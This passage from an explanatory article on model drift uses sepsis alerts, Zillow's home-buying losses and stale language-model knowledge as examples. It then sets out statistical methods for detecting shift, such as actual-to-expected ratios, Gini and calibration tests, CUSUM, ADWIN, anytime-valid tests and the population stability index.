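Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone would raise the share of patients with an alert. If none of the patients who disappeared from the wards had ever triggered an alert, the hospitals would still have had 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to 14%. Cancelled operations can't account for the other 410 alerts a day, which must have come from patients who were new or whose condition had changed.

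It is less clear whether those alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infection. The alert counts are good evidence that the mix of patients changed, but the evidence for concept drift is mainly the clinicians' judgement.

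The model was also weak before the pandemic. Its AUC was 0.63 for hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 across independent evaluations, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. The disagreement is partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of Michigan's evaluation team says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that it defines sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Distribution shift can explain the jump in alerts in 2020, but not an AUC that was already low in 2019.

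The effect of slower change in a hospital can be easier to measure. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 performed on patients from 2017–2019. Out of 100 patients in the later period, about 11 would have sepsis. Compared with its performance in the earlier period, the model would miss one more of those 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. That increase in false alarms matters, but a ward would be much less likely to notice it than a sudden doubling in the share of patients with alerts.

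### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018. It used an algorithm and pricing analysts to set its cash offers, then renovated and resold the homes. To make a profit, it had to predict what a home would sell for some months later.

In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down $304 million on homes it had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and forecast another $240–265 million of losses in the fourth. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had been far less predictable than the company expected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had struggled to assess the pandemic housing market. A model trained on earlier sales would face concept drift in such a market.

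Sale prices arrived too late to give Zillow much warning. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so it could not yet check most of its recent offers against a sale price. In mid-October Zillow paused its purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid.

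Investors who sued Zillow blame management as well as the algorithm. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarizes their complaint, which alleges that Zillow was behind its competitors and started a programme to buy homes faster. Managers in the programme allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then turned down work, and unsold homes piled up. The court allowed investors to sue as a group without deciding whether these allegations are true.

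The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld that decision, and Zillow (2026) was still asking the Supreme Court to review it in August 2026. Zillow argued in the appeal that it had not revealed the manual increases until 9 November 2021, so the dispute seems to be more about what investors knew than about whether the increases happened.

The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and 7% of $400,000 is $28,000. By this rough calculation, if managers had added the full 7% to every offer, the increases alone could account for most of the write-down, while an average increase of 2% would account for about a quarter.

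Zillow would probably have overpaid for some homes even in a steady market, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose an algorithm values half of all homes 5% too high and half 5% too low, so that a test on all homes would show an average error of zero. If 60% of the owners with high offers and 20% of those with low offers accept, the company still overpays by 2.5% on average for the homes it buys.

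The backlog also made prediction harder, because a home that takes six months to resell requires a longer forecast than one that takes three. The changing market was probably a large part of the problem, but the $304 million does not measure how far the algorithm's accuracy fell.

### Language models after their training cutoff

A large language model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date. Its parameters then stay the same until the developer trains it again, while the world keeps changing.

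The correct answer to some questions changes over time, which is called concept drift. For example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change after an election. Other questions concern events after the training cutoff, about which the model has no information. The training text also usually underrepresents the last few months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years after they happen.

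Changes to software libraries cause a similar problem for models that write code. If a new version of a library renames a function, a model trained mostly on older code will tend to use the old name, and the program will stop with an error. This can happen even if the new version came out before the model's training cutoff, because older examples still outnumber new ones. A change in a function's default settings is more dangerous, because the program may run without an error and return the wrong result.

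How much accuracy a language model loses depends heavily on the questions it is asked. If 3% of the answers to a fixed list of factual questions change each year, a model that knew every answer at its cutoff will get 97% right after one year and 91% after three. On questions about last week's news, it could get almost every answer wrong from the start. A figure for how quickly language models go out of date is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions it covers.

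Retrieval, such as web search, adds current documents to the model's input. The model's parameters don't change, so the benefit depends on finding the right document. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions about recent events correctly without the right page and 95% with it. If search finds that page for 80% of the questions, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 80%, which recovers most of the loss. Search can also lower accuracy by returning an outdated page, and the model may repeat what it learned in training even when the retrieved page contradicts it.

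Comparing a model's scores on questions about events before and after its training cutoff can exaggerate how much accuracy it loses as its training data age. Questions about later events may require forecasting, which is difficult for any model, whereas those about earlier events test recall. A fairer test would give the same questions to a second model that differs only in its later cutoff. In practice, newer models usually differ in other ways too, such as size or training method.

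### Harder data or an outdated model?

The same difficulty affects any comparison between periods. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, try to resolve it by comparing an old model with one trained on data from the later period. They call the newer model an oracle. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy on data from time τ of a model trained at time t, their Temporal Transfer Ratio is

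g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Suppose a model was 90% accurate in its own period and is 72% accurate today. If a newly trained model reaches 80% today, the ratio of the old model's accuracy to the new one's is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90. Of the 18 points lost, 10 are due to harder data and 8 to the model's age. An insurer could make the same comparison between an old pricing GLM and one fitted to recent claims, using a measure of error instead of accuracy.

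Iovine and colleagues define three further measures:

- The Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS) is the old model's average accuracy over the next n periods, divided by the oracles' average accuracy over the same periods.
- The Stability Horizon is the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t + h) is at least δ, where δ is the share of the oracle's accuracy that the user requires.
- The Drift Horizon is the first h at which a running total S_h exceeds a limit λ. The total starts at zero, and S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε), where ε is a small allowance for random variation.

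Researchers tested several training methods on two image collections. One of them, Yearbook, contains portraits of American high-school students from 1930 to 2013, which the models had to classify as male or female. Around 1970, one model's accuracy fell from 99% on its own period to 77% on later years. The researchers also compared it with "oracle" models trained on data from those later years. Its accuracy was about 90% of the oracles' (a ratio called TAS), which implies that the oracles reached only about 86%. By this estimate, about 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder data and 9 from the model's failure to adapt.

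A TAS of 90% makes the old model look better than it is. If the classes are balanced, guessing would be right about half the time, which would earn a TAS of 58% against an oracle with 86% accuracy. Measured from that 50% baseline, the old model kept 27 of the oracle's 36 percentage points of advantage over guessing, or three quarters.

On Yearbook, by contrast, the lowest later accuracy for standard training was 70.3%, and the lowest TAS was 73.1%. If both belong to the same training year, the oracles reached about 96%, and almost all of the shortfall was a failure to adapt. The "difficulty" the method measures therefore depends on the kind of model used as the oracle as well as on the data. An oracle can also be weak because it has only one year of training data. When the old model beats it, Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1.

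The second collection, FMoW-Time, consists of satellite images that the models sorted by land use, such as airport or hospital. The table gives results for four of the six methods.

| Method | Accuracy, same period | Accuracy, later periods | TAS | Stability Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each new year | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years |
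| Momentum contrastive learning (MoCo) | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 years |

MoCo had the highest accuracy on data from its own period but lost 11.5 points on later data. A-GEM lost only 9.3 points, but its accuracy was low to begin with. Its TAS is much lower than MoCo's.

The horizons in years need more caution. For the Stability Horizon, Iovine and colleagues set δ at 0.6, so a model counts as stable as long as it keeps at least 60% of the oracle's accuracy. A hospital or an insurer would probably want far more, and a stricter requirement can only shorten the horizon.

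The Drift Horizon doesn't distinguish between data becoming harder to predict and a model failing to adapt, because it uses the old model's raw accuracy rather than its ratio to the oracle's. It also counts improvements as drift, because it takes the absolute value of the change in accuracy. The results are around six years for every method, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit to adaptation. But the test covered only six future years, and they recorded a 7 whenever a model didn't cross the drift threshold in that time. Eight of the ten values for fine-tuning are 7s, so its average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the test.

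### Models that stayed accurate

Some models in the study by Vela and colleagues kept nearly the same accuracy for several years. One that predicted patient traffic at a hospital did so despite serious outliers and a downward trend in the data. Another, a ridge regression that predicted the weather, stayed accurate through large seasonal changes, while a neural network on the same data began to fail after a year. This one comparison can't show whether complex models generally decay faster than simple ones.

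Even the sepsis model may not have become worse at ranking patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that Michigan and three other health systems used the original version for live alerts until they installed its successor, so Michigan must have ended its pause. In data from 2023 to 2025, the original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The lowest is slightly above the 0.63 for Michigan before the pandemic. The two evaluations defined sepsis differently and covered different groups of patients, so they don't show that the model improved, but they give no sign of a lasting decline.

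## How is shift detected when outcomes are known?

Once outcomes are known, an analyst can compare them with the model's predictions. A gap too large to be explained by chance suggests that something has changed. Deciding what counts as too large is harder, especially if the analyst checks every month and the newest outcomes are incomplete.

### Actual against expected claims

Actuaries divide the number of claims that occurred by the number the model predicted. This ratio is called actual to expected, or A/E. In the fleet example, the unchanged model still predicts a claim frequency of 0.0585 after the true frequency has fallen to 0.051. A portfolio with 5,000 vehicle-years in a quarter would produce about 255 claims against 292.5 expected, an A/E ratio of 0.87.

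If claim counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, here 17.1, so a shortfall of 37.5 claims is 2.2 standard deviations. Because the actual count varies from quarter to quarter around 255, the shortfall would exceed two standard deviations in about 58% of quarters.

An insurer with 500 vehicle-years per quarter has to wait much longer. It expects 29.25 claims and gets about 25.5, a shortfall of 0.69 standard deviations. Pooling n quarters multiplies the shortfall in standard deviations by √n, so it takes nine quarters to reach 2 standard deviations. Real claim counts tend to vary more than the Poisson distribution implies, because bad weather affects many drivers at once. If the variance were twice the Poisson value, even the bigger insurer's shortfall would be only 1.6 standard deviations.

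The errors in frequency and severity partly cancelled in the fleet example, but they can cancel completely. If frequency is 13% below the prediction and severity is 15% above it, the total is 0.87 × 1.15 = 1.00 times the prediction. The total is also noisier than the number of claims, because a few large claims can dominate it. If the standard deviation of individual claim costs is 1.5 times their mean, the total for 255 claims has a standard error of about 11%, compared with 6% for the number of claims. An insurer therefore learns more from separate ratios for frequency and severity than from the total.

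Separate ratios for age groups, regions and types of car can locate a problem, but they produce more false alarms. With 40 ratios and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, two will look wrong on average even if the model is perfect. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) combines the groups into a single test for models that predict probabilities. The analyst divides patients into fixed ranges of predicted risk and keeps four totals for each range: patients, expected events, observed events and expected variance. In simulations of a calibrated model, the test gave a false alarm in about 5% of runs, as intended. After 2,000 patients, it detected overly extreme predictions in 99% of runs.

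If these totals accumulate from the first day of use, a long stable period can hide a recent change. Suppose the larger insurer's model is right for eight quarters and the frequency then falls. The ninth quarter alone is 2.2 standard deviations below expectation, but all nine together are only 0.7 below. Restarting the totals each month or quarter avoids this but leaves less data in each test.

### Testing ranking and calibration separately

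An A/E ratio of 0.87 doesn't show whether reducing every prediction by 13% would repair the model. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) proposes a procedure for insurers that first tests how well the model ranks risks, then tests its calibration. The procedure suits an annual cycle. For example, an insurer develops a model in 2024 using claims from 2020 to 2023, then uses it to set prices for 2025. When the 2024 claims become available during 2025, the insurer uses them to decide whether to keep the model for 2026.

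The calibration tests start from deviance loss, which compares the likelihood of the observed claims under the model with their likelihood under a perfect fit. Under the Poisson assumption, a policy with N claims and a prediction of m claims contributes

2 × (m − N + N ln(N/m))

or simply 2m if it has no claims. With a prediction of 0.05, a policy without a claim contributes 0.10 and a policy with one claim contributes 4.09. Like squared error, the average therefore rises with claim frequency even if every prediction is correct. Brauer and colleagues don't use it directly as an alarm, because it is sensitive to outliers and has no fixed scale across datasets. Instead, they split it using a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

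loss = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the loss from predicting the average frequency for every policy. Miscalibration is the loss an analyst could remove by correcting the predictions while keeping their order. The correction uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the predicted frequency rises. Discrimination is how much lower the loss is with the corrected predictions than with the average.

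In the French motor portfolio that Brauer and colleagues used, uncertainty was about 44.11, discrimination 2.31 and miscalibration 0.16 (all in hundredths). Subtracting discrimination from uncertainty and adding miscalibration gives a total loss of 41.96. The true model had a loss of 41.93, so almost all of the remaining loss was due to chance. The total loss of a good pricing model was only about 5% lower than that of a useless one, which is another reason not to rely on the total.

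A model is auto-calibrated if policies with the same predicted claim frequency have that frequency on average, so that each price group pays for its own claims. Such a model has no miscalibration apart from chance. Delong and Wüthrich (2025), in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates*, point out that auto-calibration is a weaker condition than being correct for every type of customer. Two types of customer with the same price could have opposite errors, and a test of auto-calibration would miss them.

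Brauer and colleagues divide miscalibration into a global part and a local part. For the global part, the analyst adjusts every prediction m with the same two numbers:

ln(m′) = β₀ + β₁ ln(m)

If β₀ is −0.14 and β₁ is 1, every prediction falls by 13%. If β₁ is below 1, the differences in predicted frequency between customers shrink. With β₁ at 0.9, a fourfold difference becomes 3.5-fold. Global miscalibration is the loss that this adjustment removes, and local miscalibration is the further loss that isotonic regression removes.

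Isotonic regression also fits noise, so even a calibrated model appears to have some miscalibration. To allow for this, the analyst simulates claims many times, assuming the model is calibrated, and measures the miscalibration in each simulation. The p-value is the share of simulations with at least as much miscalibration as the real data.

The ranking test uses the Gini score. In the version Brauer and colleagues use, the analyst plots the cumulative share of claims against the cumulative share of exposure, starting with the highest predictions. The score is the area between this curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect ordering.

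To estimate how much the score varies by chance, the analyst takes a held-out sample from the training period, draws policies from it at random with replacement, and recalculates the score several hundred times. This procedure, a bootstrap, gives a mean and a standard deviation σ. The test statistic is

z = (Gini score on new data − bootstrap mean) / σ

With 67,801 policies, σ was about 0.012, but with 500 it was 0.14. The model's score was about 0.29, so a small insurer with 500 policies could barely distinguish it from a random ordering.

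The formula can understate the role of chance when the bootstrap mean comes from resampling a single held-out sample, because that sample's score also varies by chance. The difference between the scores of two equally large samples has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score, so a nominal 5% test would give a false alarm about 17% of the time. Dividing the difference by √2 × σ would correct this.

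In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) warn that the Gini score can mislead analysts who use it to choose between models, because how it weights errors depends on the model's predictions. Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it compares a model with its own past performance. But a different mix of customers can still change the score, so Brauer and colleagues advise comparing samples of similar size and composition.

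The ranking test comes first because the calibration tests assume that the model orders risks correctly. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two predictions, so it can't repair a faulty ranking. The results lead to the following decisions:

| Ranking | Global calibration | Local calibration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Keep the model |
| Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged | Recalibrate |
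| Unchanged | Either | Changed | Refit |
| Changed | Either | Either | Refit |

### A portfolio with known drift

Brauer and colleagues tested their procedure on a public French dataset of about 678,000 motor policies. They fitted a generalized linear model (GLM), treated its predictions as the true claim frequencies, and generated artificial claims from them, so they could change those frequencies by a known amount. As the pricing model to monitor, they used a second GLM that left out population density and an interaction between the driver's age and claims record, because a real insurer's model also misses some risk factors.

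Before any drift, the model predicted a frequency of 7.39% on the test policies, and the simulated frequency was 7.19%. The calibration test gave a p-value of 0.56, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

They then multiplied the claim frequency of drivers over 30 by 1 + s × (age − 30)/age. When s is 0.5, a 60-year-old's claim frequency is 25% higher. The portfolio and the model's predictions stayed the same, so the change was pure concept drift.

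| Drift (s) | Gini, pricing model | Gini, true model | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.268 | 0.275 | −1.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.272 | −2.31 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.255 | 0.286 | −2.42 | 0.02 |

A test at the 5% level would have missed the mildest drift. After simulating each case 1,000 times, Brauer and colleagues conclude that a 5% test misses too many real changes, and suggest a level of 32% or higher. At 32%, the insurer investigates whenever the score moves by one standard deviation, so about one check in three raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. They argue that an unnecessary review is usually less costly than leaving a bad model in use.

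The z value depends on both the model's faults and how predictable the claims are. Between no drift and s = 0.5, the pricing model's Gini score fell by 0.033, but the true model's score also fell, by 0.019. At s = 0.8, the gap between the two models was about twice as large as at s = 0.5, yet z was almost the same. Each row comes from one random set of claims, so chance also affects these comparisons.

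The Gini test is also a slow way to detect this drift. Every driver over 30 has more claims, so total claims rise too. If the average increase were 10%, the A/E ratio would be about five standard deviations above 1. The Gini test is more useful for checking whether adjusting the overall level would be enough.

In another scenario, every driver's claim frequency rose by 10%. The ranking test detected no change (p = 0.72), the global calibration test detected a clear one (p < 0.001), and the local test detected none (p = 0.29). The procedure correctly indicated that the model needed recalibration.

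Changes in record-keeping can cause false alarms in these tests. Insurers often split one policy-year into several rows, for instance to store the date of each claim. When Brauer and colleagues split their test data this way, the GLM's coefficients stayed the same, but its Gini score fell from 0.289 to 0.277 and its deviance loss almost tripled. The Gini score's fall was about one standard deviation, large enough to trigger a review at the 32% level. Brauer and colleagues recommend combining each policyholder's rows before running the tests.

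### Detectors that run continuously

With an annual review, a change in January may go unnoticed until the following year. A sequential detector updates its result whenever new outcomes arrive. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. To detect a fall in claims, it calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

where z_t is the shortfall in period t, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for chance, usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold h. When claims match the model, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero, so old results don't dilute new ones.

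For the insurer with 500 vehicle-years per quarter, the shift is 0.69 standard deviations, so k is about 0.35. A standard approximation gives these average waiting times:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the real shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 quarters | 5.5 quarters |
| 3 | 59 quarters | 8 quarters |
| 4 | 133 quarters | 11 quarters |

Each step up in the threshold more than doubles the time between false alarms but lengthens the detection delay by less than 75%. No threshold gives both rare false alarms and fast detection, because 500 vehicle-years of data don't contain much information.

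The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a classifier's error rate, p. After i predictions, the standard deviation of p is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). The detector stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. According to *skmultiflow.drift detection.DDM*, a documentation page for the scikit-multiflow software library, DDM issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min. Software can start saving records at the warning and use them to train a new model if the alarm follows.

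Suppose a classifier gets 10% of its first 1,000 predictions wrong, and its error rate then doubles. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) typically gives an alarm after about 240 more predictions. If the model had been stable for 10,000 predictions, the alarm would take about 640, because the new results are averaged with more old ones.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, deals with this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a limit, it drops the older part and reports a change. In the basic version, for errors between 0 and 1, the limit is

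ε = √[ (1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) ]

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ at 0.05 and 500 results in each part, the averages must differ by 15 percentage points. With 5,000 in each, about 5 points is enough. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so the analyst doesn't have to choose its length.

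DDM and ADWIN suit applications with frequent feedback, such as spam filters. A motor insurer could run ADWIN on its prediction errors, but most policies have no claim in a given year, so each policy provides little information.

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst uses it once. Twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, and 52 weekly tests have a 93% chance. Tests on overlapping data are less independent, so this chance grows more slowly, but an analyst who keeps testing will still get a false alarm eventually.

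*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems where one language model grades another's answers. A z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, gave a false alarm on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. When the data did change, some alarms only appeared to be successful detections. On one dataset, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change.

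An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst looks. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and makes a series of bets against the model, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. If the model is right, the expected balance never exceeds one dollar, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm only at $20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false one to at most 5%.

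The small insurer could bet on a quarterly average of 25.5 claims rather than 29.25. After a quarter with N claims, it would multiply its balance by

(25.5/29.25)^N × e^3.75

which is 2.7 after a quarter with 20 claims and 0.80 after one with 29. If the true average is 25.5, the balance typically grows by about 29% a quarter and reaches $20 after about twelve quarters. A single test planned in advance needs about nine to reach two standard deviations, so permission to look at any time costs this insurer less than a year.

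This bet works badly if the change comes late. After 20 quarters without a change, the balance would typically be about half a cent, and claims would have to stay lower for more than eight years to bring it to $20. The analyst can avoid this by dividing the original dollar among bets with different starting dates.

### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, uses this approach in a detector called PITMonitor, published in March 2026. It works with models that predict a full probability distribution rather than a single number, and it has four steps:

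1. Find the percentile of each actual outcome within its predicted distribution. This number is the probability integral transform, or PIT. For a calibrated model, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Rank each new PIT among all the earlier ones. If calibration hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Bet that new ranks will fall where all the ranks so far have been most common.
4. Combine bets that start at every possible date, and give an alarm when the total reaches 20.

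PITMonitor detects changes in calibration by comparing new PITs with old ones, so it won't be triggered by a model whose predictions have always been 10% too high. An analyst still needs an A/E ratio or a similar check to find errors that were there from the start.

Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three kinds of drift, with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. The abrupt and gradual changes affected all inputs, while the local one began in part of the input space and spread. The delays in the table are averages, measured in observations.

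| Detector | False alarm before the change | Detected abrupt change | Delay, abrupt | Delay, gradual | Delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure. PITMonitor's advantage is that its guarantee covers a stream of any length, whereas ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate was measured only on these streams of 2,500 observations. A team that monitors a model for years might value the guarantee, but this experiment gives no evidence that ADWIN's false alarms would become a problem.

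The result for Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, is probably due to its settings. Farran used the software library's defaults for every detector except PITMonitor. In *Who Drifted*, a Page–Hinkley detector tuned on separate data kept false alarms to the intended rate but missed a subtle change.

PITMonitor also has limits that matter for insurance. It assumes that PITs are independent and have a stable distribution when nothing is wrong. Seasonal claims could violate this assumption. It detects shifts more slowly after a long stable history, and it may miss a brief disturbance. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) avoids such alarms by testing whether the model's average loss has risen too far, rather than whether anything has changed.

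An anytime-valid test can also separate a change in how often an outcome occurs from a change in how well the model distinguishes between cases. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, does this for models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, but the model may still correctly identify those most likely to do so. Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only how well the model predicts which loans are repaid. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers repay early in a month, the test measures how strongly the model's scores predict which 300.

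Xu applied the tests to Freddie Mac loans from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model retrained every year and another frozen in 2015. The level test gave its first alarm for both models in January 2018. The main test of the scores found no unacceptable weakening in either model, but a more general test detected a decline for the frozen model in April 2018. In simulations without any change, the general test gave a false alarm for that model in about 2% of runs.

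The same study suggests caution about monthly AUC figures. Simulations that held the relation between scores and repayment constant reproduced 70% of the variation in the retrained model's monthly AUC over this period (95% interval 48–100%). Most of the variation could therefore come from chance and the changing mix of loans.

### When claims arrive late

Drivers may report a crash weeks later, and an injury claim can take years to settle, so recent periods look better than they are. Suppose the model predicted 292.5 claims for a quarter that will eventually produce 330. If policyholders have reported only 85% of those claims so far, the insurer has a count of about 280. The A/E ratio is then 0.96 instead of 1.13, and the insurer seems to be charging slightly too much when it is charging too little.

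*Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, recommends waiting until records are complete before measuring accuracy. But waiting can make an alarm useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when a mental-health model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the model began to deteriorate when outcomes were available immediately, but it never went off during the simulation when outcomes were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health.

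Actuaries avoid some of the wait by estimating how many claims are still to come. Marais and Grove (2026), in *Supervising the Chain Ladder*, explain the most common method. Let C_{i,j} be the total claims from accident period i after j periods of development. The chain ladder estimates growth from one age to the next as

f_j = Σ C_{i,j+1} / Σ C_{i,j}

where both sums cover the accident periods that have already reached age j + 1. If payments grow by a factor of 1.5 between the first and second years, by 1.1 between the second and third, and then stop, an accident year with $1 million paid after one year should eventually cost $1.65 million.

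The same idea works for the A/E ratio. If policyholders normally report 80% of claims by the end of the quarter, the larger insurer should compare its reported claims with 234 rather than 292.5. At the lower claim frequency it would have about 204, a shortfall of 2.0 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 once all the claims are in. Testing early therefore makes the shortfall only slightly harder to detect, provided that the 80% is right.

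If reporting has slowed and the true share is 75%, an accurate model will appear to overpredict. The error is about one standard deviation for 5,000 vehicle-years, which the insurer would probably ignore, but three for 50,000, which is enough to convince the insurer, wrongly, that the model overpredicts. More data reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how quickly claims are reported.

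Marais and Grove call a change in the speed of settlement "pattern drift". A court backlog or a new claims-handling process could cause it. Suppose an accident year will cost $1.65 million as before, but the insurer pays only $825,000 in the first year instead of $1 million. Applying the old pattern to the lower payment gives an estimate of $1.36 million, which is 17.5% too low. This could look like the effect of safer cars if analysts had only payment data. Comparing payments with the number of reported claims would help tell the two apart, since slower payment doesn't reduce the number of crashes.

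Marais and Grove give an example from a small US insurer's liability claims, where payments had slowed over time. The standard chain ladder, applied to payments, overestimated the total cost by only 3.5%. But the insurer had already paid most of that total, so the estimate of what it still owed was 47% too high. A version that gave much more weight to recent years, smoothed the pattern and drew on the insurer's case estimates was 1% too low. They chose this dataset to demonstrate the method, so the improvement may not be typical.

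The example also shows how much the estimate depends on judgement about the future. Marais and Grove supposed that an actuary expected settlement to take four months longer than the recent data implied. This assumption moved the estimate from 1% too low to 56% too high. The actuary could not have tested it against past data when making it.

Delong and Wüthrich note in their work on calibration tests that a bias in estimates of unsettled claims can also pass into premiums, because insurers use those estimates in pricing. An insurer that refits its model on underestimated recent claims will set prices too low, and an A/E ratio based on the same estimates will make those prices look correct.

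## How is shift detected before outcomes arrive?

A bank that predicts defaults over the next twelve months has to wait a year to learn how accurate its predictions were. In the meantime, it can compare the inputs in a current window, such as the latest month, with those in a reference window, usually the training period. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the input distribution, P(X), has changed. It is harder to tell whether the model has become less accurate, and every method of doing so without outcomes relies on an assumption about how outcomes relate to inputs.

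### The population stability index

Banks usually make this comparison with the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst sorts records into categories, such as age bands, and calculates

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

where q is a category's share in the reference window and p is its share now. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another.

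In the fleet example, the equipped share rises from 10% to 60% and the unequipped share falls from 90% to 40%:

PSI = (0.6 − 0.1) ln(0.6/0.1) + (0.4 − 0.9) ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.896 + 0.405 = 1.301

This change puts the index at five times the usual alarm level of 0.25. If the equipped share rose by five percentage points a year, the index would pass 0.25 at a share of about 29%, nearly four years after the insurer fitted the model. By then the model would be overestimating claim frequency by 5%.

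The insurer can calculate this index only if it records equipment. If it records age alone and its customers' ages don't change, p equals q in every age band and the index stays at zero, apart from chance variation, even as the model's predicted claim frequency goes from correct to 15% too high. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar warning about models that predict which customers will accept an offer. The mix of customers may be stable while a different sales agent changes how many accept.

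The index also doesn't measure how much a factor matters. If the share of blue cars rose from 10% to 60%, the PSI would again be 1.30, though colour presumably has little effect on claims. The formula also fails when a category is missing from one of the windows, because the logarithm becomes infinite. An insurer that monitored model years would have this problem every year.

### Where the 0.25 level comes from

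*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the alarm level to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model. These thresholds do not depend on sample size or the cost of a wrong decision. Yurdakul and Naranjo object in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that banks use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss changes.

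Chance alone produces a positive PSI. If nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of current records and B is the number of categories, so the average PSI is about (B − 1)/n. For 50 borrowers and ten categories, that average is 0.18, close to the alarm level. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets with ten equal-sized categories for each case below.

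| Borrowers | PSI of 0.25 or more when nothing has changed | PSI of 0.25 or more when the true value is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

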